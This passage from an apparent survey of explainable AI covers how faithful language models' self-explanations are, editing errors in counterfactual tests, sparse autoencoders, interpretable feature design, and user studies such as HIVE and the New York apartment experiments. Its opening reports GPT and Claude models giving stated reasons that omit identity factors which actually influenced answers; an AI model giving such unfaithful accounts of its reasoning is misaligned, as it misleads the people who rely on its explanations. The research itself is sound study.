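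The same pattern appeared across 30 such questions, with both GPT models' explanations regularly mentioning behaviour and leaving out identity, whatever the real effects were. This finding is more general than a score for any one sentence, but some of that generality comes from the method's assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size. The overall faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. With so few questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so this ranking could be wrong.

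Different concepts can also carry the same information. One medical question describes a patient who "is noted to be anorexic", calls herself fat and refuses hospital meals. All three models always gave the eating disorder as a reason for their answer, but removing it had an effect of at most 0.04. Matton and colleagues suggest that the models could still infer the disorder from the rest of the description. If so, the stated reason was true, and it was wrong to count it against the models.

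Replacing a concept is safer than removing it, because a model is likely to use the value given instead of inferring one from the other details. Matton and colleagues also plan to alter related concepts together. Testing every combination of the roughly ten concepts in each medical question would take around 1,000 versions of the question, compared with about ten when altering one concept at a time.

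### When an edit changes too much

The results also depend on how well the second model edits the questions. Matton and colleagues checked 50 altered questions from each dataset by hand and found faults in 6% of the questions about social bias and 10% of the medical ones.

Some edits changed more than the intended concept. In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets, a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o was supposed to swap their races, which would have made them a White man and a Black woman. But it also swapped their genders, so that a White woman fidgeted and a Black man asked about prices. If the model's answer changes, we can't tell whether race or gender was responsible, and a model that responded only to gender would seem to respond to race.

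Other edits changed too little. When GPT-4o tried to remove a patient's gender, the text still called him "he". Another edit deleted an ultrasound finding that the question asked about, which made the question incoherent. Such mistakes can make a concept's effect look too small, or cause the experiment to measure the model's reaction to a confusing text instead.

The list of concepts can also be faulty. For one patient with chest pain, GPT-4o listed "reason for the visit" and "symptoms" as separate concepts, although both consisted of the same three symptoms. Neither can change without the other, so they should be one feature. Matton and colleagues found overlapping concepts in two of the 15 questions they checked from each dataset.

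They expect these errors to have little effect on the averages because there are few of them. But one bad edit can determine the explanation of a single answer, so they checked the edits behind every individual result they present. Anyone using the method to explain one decision should do the same by comparing the two versions word by word and listing every change.

### Features learned from a model's internal activity

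Researchers can also let a program find the features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, and people can often recognise what a pattern stands for. But researchers have to choose how many patterns the dictionary contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes and finds that larger ones contain some patterns similar to those in smaller ones and others that the smaller ones lack. A second autoencoder can also break the patterns down into finer ones that people can still interpret. The paper concludes that the choice of size is subjective and that larger dictionaries are unlikely to lead to one set of units that suits every purpose. Learned features can suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, but researchers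 still have to decide how fine-grained the concepts in an explanation should be.

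## Which features people understand

*The Need for Interpretable Features* describes five projects in which Zytek and colleagues explained models to experts who knew little about machine learning: social workers, teachers of online courses, security analysts, doctors and satellite operators. In every project, confusion about the features was a major obstacle to using the model.

The social workers had to decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A model gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on more than 400 features. The model was a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds, and people had chosen its features by hand and described them in ordinary English. Even so, the features confused the social workers more than the model or the type of explanation did. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food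 aid, seemed unrelated to the risk of abuse.

Researchers often ask for interpretable features without defining them. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention such features. Only 30 gave even a brief definition, and only one measured how well users understood a feature. Seven of the definitions required only that people had chosen or engineered the features, or that the features resembled ones people would choose. The 400 features that confused the social workers would have met that requirement.

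### Seven properties of a feature

Zytek and colleagues replace the single word "interpretable" with several properties that a feature can have or lack.

| Property | Meaning | A feature that has it | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readers know the words and codes | "Mother is missing date of birth" | "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | It uses the wording most natural to readers | "The child has no siblings" | "The child has siblings: false" |
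| Understandable | It refers to something real that readers can reason about | Age | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Readers have reason to think it is related to the outcome | A car's horsepower, for its top speed | The car's colour |
| Abstract concept | It combines several measurements into an idea that readers use | Participation in an online course | Hours of video watched |
| Trackable | Readers can find the raw data behind it | Average heart rate, shown with the recorded heart rates | Average heart rate alone |
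| Simulatable | Readers could calculate it from the raw data | "Total miles travelled per year" | "Yearly miles travelled", which could be a total, an average or a trend |

Some of these properties imply others. A human-worded feature is always readable, and a simulatable one is always trackable. But a feature can be understandable without being meaningful. One expert in child welfare understood that two parents' dates of birth were missing, but couldn't imagine why this would lower the child's risk.

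Which properties matter most depends on what the reader wants to do. The social workers trusted their own judgment of cases and mainly wanted the model to highlight information they had missed, so they needed meaningful features. Someone who hopes to learn something new from a model may accept features that are understandable but not meaningful. If developers remove every feature that seems unrelated to the outcome, the model can't reveal a relationship that nobody expected.

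### From the model's features to the reader's

Some of the changes Zytek and colleagues recommend undo what an engineer did to the data. In a dataset about forests, the engineer may have split the name of the wilderness area into several yes/no columns and rescaled an elevation of 3,179 metres to 0.784. The explanation should give the original name and the elevation in metres. If the engineer filled in missing values with estimates, the explanation should mark the estimates. The satellite operators asked for this because they couldn't tell real readings from filled-in ones.

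Other changes summarise the data. An ecologist would find "subalpine" or "foothills" more useful than a range from 2,525 to 3,192 metres, which comes from dividing the forest elevations into equally wide bins. The social workers likewise relied on age groups based on child development, such as infants, toddlers and teenagers. An explanation can also use the total of closely related columns, such as the numbers of earlier referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. Experts can combine less similar measurements with their own formula, such as one that turns the amounts of sunlight at 9 am, noon and 3 pm into a single "light level".

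A familiar summary must still be tested like any other coarse feature, because a model may treat two subalpine forests differently. Someone can also choose a summary to hide something. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a higher risk of reoffending for Black people. If its developer merges race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", the explanation conceals the effect of race.

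### Experts who prefer raw data

The security analysts, however, found the relevant log entries more useful than the model's high-level features. They were looking for malware that generates many internet domain names and tries each one until it reaches the attacker. The features summarised each computer's activity, for example by counting failed requests and measuring how random the requested names were, but the analysts had to investigate the individual names.

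Six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years of experience, saw SHAP attributions for a model that predicted complications after heart surgery. The attributions were for features such as a patient's average pulse, and the clinicians often found the original pulse signal easier to interpret. An average also leaves out information a doctor might need, since a steady pulse and one that swings between high and low can have the same average.

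These cases are evidence against a general rule that higher-level features are easier to understand. A log entry is low-level, but analysts have years of practice reading logs, whereas nobody has learned to interpret single pixels. The analysts mainly had trouble selecting the few relevant entries from a long log. Zytek and colleagues suggest connecting the summary to the raw data so that readers see both. These findings come from working with experts, however, rather than from experiments that compared the two kinds of features.

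### Does translation help?

Pyreal, the software that replaced latitude and longitude with San Bruno in the house-price explanation, automates many of these changes. In one test, Zytek and colleagues showed 94 people explanations of house prices and of students' exam results. Each person saw translated features for one dataset and the model's own features for the other, and rated each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5.

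| Participants | Translated features | Model's features |
|---|---|---|
| 28 people with little data experience | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| 36 people with more data experience | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| 30 people who had worked in real estate | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The last row includes only the explanations of house prices. Translation helped its intended audience, but people with more data experience rated the model's own features higher. In a second test, 20 other people saw both versions side by side. The 12 with little machine-learning experience chose the translated version in 110 of 120 comparisons, and the other eight chose it in 61 of 80. So the more experienced group's preference depended on how the researchers asked the question.

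The comments from the first test are more informative than the ratings. Of the 23 people with little data experience who said what made the untranslated explanations less useful, 21 had trouble with the features or their values. One asked what −0.58 bedrooms meant. Only nine people reported any such confusion about the translated versions. People also questioned the model itself, for example by objecting that income had too much influence on the predicted price. They made seven such comments about translated explanations and one about untranslated ones.

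Plain wording did not prevent every misunderstanding. Each row of the housing data describes a block of houses, but some of the real estate workers thought it described a single house. One of them couldn't understand how a house could have 190 bedrooms. The instructions had explained that each row was a block, so a definition at the start may not be enough when a feature resembles something the reader already knows.

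Translation can also affect an explanation's accuracy. Pyreal adds the contributions of latitude and longitude to get the contribution of a neighbourhood. As with the yes/no columns for job type, this sum generally differs from the Shapley value that location would have as a single feature. Zytek and colleagues did not formally check how faithful translated explanations are to the model, leaving that for future work. Neither test asked people to predict what the model would do.

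### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and distance from the subway. The experiments varied whether the model used two of these facts or all eight, and whether people could see its formula. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction.

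In the first experiment, people had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. Showing them the model's formula helped when it had two features, but not when it had eight. Those who saw the two-feature formula came closest, with an average error about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups, which is a large difference. (The effect sizes here are calculated from the reported test statistics and group sizes.) Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula.

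Being able to predict the model did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. On average, they would have done better to follow it exactly. Those who saw the formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

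Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a mistake. Neither model compared the number of bathrooms with the number of bedrooms, so both overpriced apartments with too many bathrooms. A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it predicted about $1.5 million. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

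Everyone's screen showed the facts needed to spot the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the formula gave them too much to look at. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula made no significant difference for them, but people who got no warning again corrected the price less when they saw the formula, by about 0.35 standard deviations.

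An explanation can therefore use a few familiar features and still distract people from the one that matters. The remedies that worked in these experiments were having people judge the case first and pointing out what was unusual about it. The experiments involved one kind of model and members of the public, so the results may differ for experts or more complicated models.

### The cost of a new term

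A high-level feature makes an explanation shorter, but readers have to learn what it means. For example, if a bank's explanation repeatedly mentions applicants with "a permanent job and no late payments", the bank can define this as "stable finances" once and use the shorter term from then on.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured the drawbacks of both options. They invented a system that recommended food or medicine to aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants received a set of rules and some facts about an alien. They had to work out the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or say whether changing one fact would affect whether the recommendation was right. The analysis covered 367 people in six experiments.

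People took about six seconds longer to answer correctly for each additional combination of facts they had to keep in mind, but only about one second longer for each extra line in the rules. They also took longer when the rules defined a new term for a combination than when the rules repeated the full wording, by about 13 seconds in the medical version and 8 seconds in the food version. Lage and colleagues had expected the new terms to save time. People may have lost time looking up the definitions.

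None of these changes significantly affected how many answers were correct. Participants had been told to put accuracy before speed, so they may have compensated for harder explanations by taking longer. A reader in a hurry might make mistakes instead. Questions about what would happen if a fact changed were harder than questions that required working out a recommendation, and participants got more of them wrong. This matters for counterfactual explanations, which require this kind of reasoning.

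The result applies to newly invented terms. Familiar terms can help people, as the letters CIAFBINSA are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Lage and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which intermediate terms that people recognised sometimes helped them work out a system's answer faster. A bank can therefore probably use "late payment" without making its explanations much harder to understand, but should be more careful about introducing a "financial resilience index".

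### How many concepts people can use

With images, readers first have to recognise the concept. *FaCT* (2025) tested this by representing each concept with the ten images that activated it most strongly. The 38 people who completed its survey saw the relevant parts of the images highlighted for some concepts but not for others. *ConEx* (2026) showed 58 people a photo with one concept highlighted and asked them to choose the matching concept from five candidates. They also had to describe each candidate they recognised in one or two words. If people describe the same concept in very different words, it has no shared meaning for them, even if each person feels sure they understood it.

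*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested whether people could use concepts to predict a model's output. Each of 125 people looked at ten photos of places such as bedrooms. Three groups marked which concepts were present in each photo, using a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts depending on the group. A program used their answers to calculate a score for each of four possible classes, and the class with the highest score counted as their prediction. A fourth group saw ten example photos for each class instead of concepts.

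| Explanation | Median time per photo | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and recognised a smaller share of those in the photo, but they predicted the model's output no better. The researchers chose photos for which correct answers about the concepts would always give the model's output. The errors in the last column for the three concept groups therefore came from people failing to recognise concepts, not from a poor fit between the explanation and the model. The small advantage over example photos could be due to chance, because each group had only about 30 people and their results varied widely.

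Participants also saw how an explanation's accuracy rises with the number of concepts, then said how many they would prefer. The most popular choice was 16 (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% wanted 64. The paper recommends using fewer than 32, although some existing methods choose from hundreds. Although more people preferred 16 concepts than 8, participants did just as well with 8 in the prediction test and took ten seconds less.

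A concept with a familiar name can also refer to different things in different datasets. The paper calculated two concept activation vectors for each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", using a different collection of photos for each vector. The average similarity between the two vectors for a concept was 0.078, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. An explanation that mentions boxes may therefore depend heavily on which photos of boxes the researchers used.

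### The parts of a bird

The explanations people like may not be the ones that help them. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds. The users saw mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for the same photos: a heatmap of important areas, similar photos from the training data, a list of concepts with scores, and boxes that matched parts of the bird with parts of birds in other photos. Fourteen users liked the matching parts best.

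Their reasons concerned the level of detail. Ten users found the heatmaps too coarse or uninformative, and a common complaint was that they only highlighted the bird. The concepts were closer to how birdwatchers think, but some users found "long beak" and "white body" too general and suggested terms such as "wingbars" and "rump". Matching parts were specific and visual but could be ambiguous, since a box around part of a bird doesn't show whether the part's colour or shape matters. One user suggested adding a description in words.

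The interviews show which explanations people want, but the mock-ups didn't show how the app really identifies birds. *HIVE* (2021) tested working versions of two kinds, heatmaps and matching parts, in 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants judged whether a model's prediction for a photo of a bird was correct. They saw the prediction and an explanation, but not the name of the species.

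| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Heatmap (BagNet) | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Matching parts (ProtoPNet) | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Matching parts in a decision tree (ProtoTree) | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Someone who believes everything also accepts all the correct predictions, so the last two columns need to be compared. People believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones by about 20 percentage points with ProtoPNet, 18 with BagNet, 5 with GradCAM and 3 with ProtoTree. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both match parts, yet they had the largest and smallest gaps, although GradCAM's was similarly small. The type of feature alone therefore doesn't determine how well people recognise mistakes.

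The methods ranked differently in a second task. People saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the model had been right, they chose correctly 71% of the time with GradCAM, 55% with ProtoPNet and 34% with ProtoTree. GradCAM's heatmaps did better here than the matching parts that the Merlin users preferred. But when the model had been wrong, success with GradCAM fell to 26%, no better than guessing.

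These comparisons have limits. ProtoTree's full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers showed participants the model's earlier steps and asked them to complete only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE separated the matching parts by class and hid how strongly each one matched, although the models use this information. It also criticises HIVE for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people interpret differently.

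Automatic scores can't replace such tests. HIVE compared people's judgments with three common measures of how well a heatmap covers the object in the photo and found almost no relationship. An explanation can highlight the right part of the image without helping anyone decide whether the model's prediction is correct.

### Choosing between explanations that all fit

When a decision is overdetermined, people also prefer some explanations to others. Pacer, Williams and colleagues studied this with invented illnesses and lakes in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (2013). In one story, a fever occurs only if two proteins are present. Disease A produces both. Disease B produces one of them, and diseases C and D each produce the other. Any one of "A", "B and C" or "B and D" would therefore explain the fever.

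Some participants explained such events in their own words, and others rated explanations that the researchers gave them. Pacer and colleagues compared the answers with four mathematical theories of explanation. In one theory, the best explanation is the most probable complete description of the case, which here would state for every disease whether the patient has it. This theory matched people's answers poorly. Two others did better, one in which a good explanation accounts for the event much better than its rivals do, and one in which an explanation includes a cause only if it influences the event enough.

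This agrees with Miller's finding that people rarely expect a complete list of causes, so a short explanation made of influential features is likely to satisfy them. But Pacer and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people chose an explanation with fewer causes even when a more complicated one was more likely to be true. A satisfied reader may therefore have received an incomplete or wrong explanation, as the woman might have if the bank had mentioned only her income.

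### A test with three tasks

Anyone choosing features can test them on people like the intended readers. The test below combines methods from these studies but has not itself been tried, so a small trial run should come first. Different groups should see the same decisions explained using different features, and one group should see the decisions without explanations.

1. **Restate the feature.** Ask people to say in their own words what the feature means and to work out its value for a new case. For "good month", they could receive a year of account entries and count the good months. The one paper in Zytek and colleagues' review that measured interpretability with users did something similar. It gave 35 people the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to calculate its value from new data. For image concepts, people can write short descriptions and match examples, as in *ConEx*.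 Wrong answers here should lead to a better name or definition before the test continues.

2. **Predict the model on new cases.** Explain one decision, then ask what the model will decide in other cases. Some should be cases to which the explanation applies and some should not, and "I can't tell" should be a possible answer. This shows whether people recognise the explanation's coverage as well as whether they understand it. Include cases in which a single fact changes, since Lage and colleagues found these harder. Use an equal number of each decision, so that people can't do well by always giving the same answer. If readers could guess the decision from general knowledge, hide the names of the classes or use an unfamiliar subject.

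3. **Spot a planted error.** Mix correct decisions with some that are wrong for a reason that a careful reader could find. In the bank's case, a file might count a refund as salary, which turns a bad month into a good one. Someone who sees only "eight good months" can't notice this, but someone who can open the account entries behind the number can. Don't announce which cases contain errors. Count how many wrong decisions people reject and how many correct ones, because an explanation that makes people distrust everything is no improvement.

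Studies should also collect ratings of usefulness, but report them separately from the three results. Researchers can find out why people fail by asking a few of them to think aloud while they work. *SketchXplain* (2026) did this with ten people who used heatmaps, outlines and sketches to identify signs of skin cancer.

The third task needs far more participants than the second if the effects are as small as they were for the New York apartments. About 20 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, the size found for predicting the model. The same chance of detecting a difference of 0.35, as in the experiment with the warning, would require about 130 per group, and a difference of 0.2 would require about 400. Recruiting participants need not cost much. One of the HIVE studies paid its 50 participants $12 an hour and cost $70 in total, although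 designing the tasks took much more effort.
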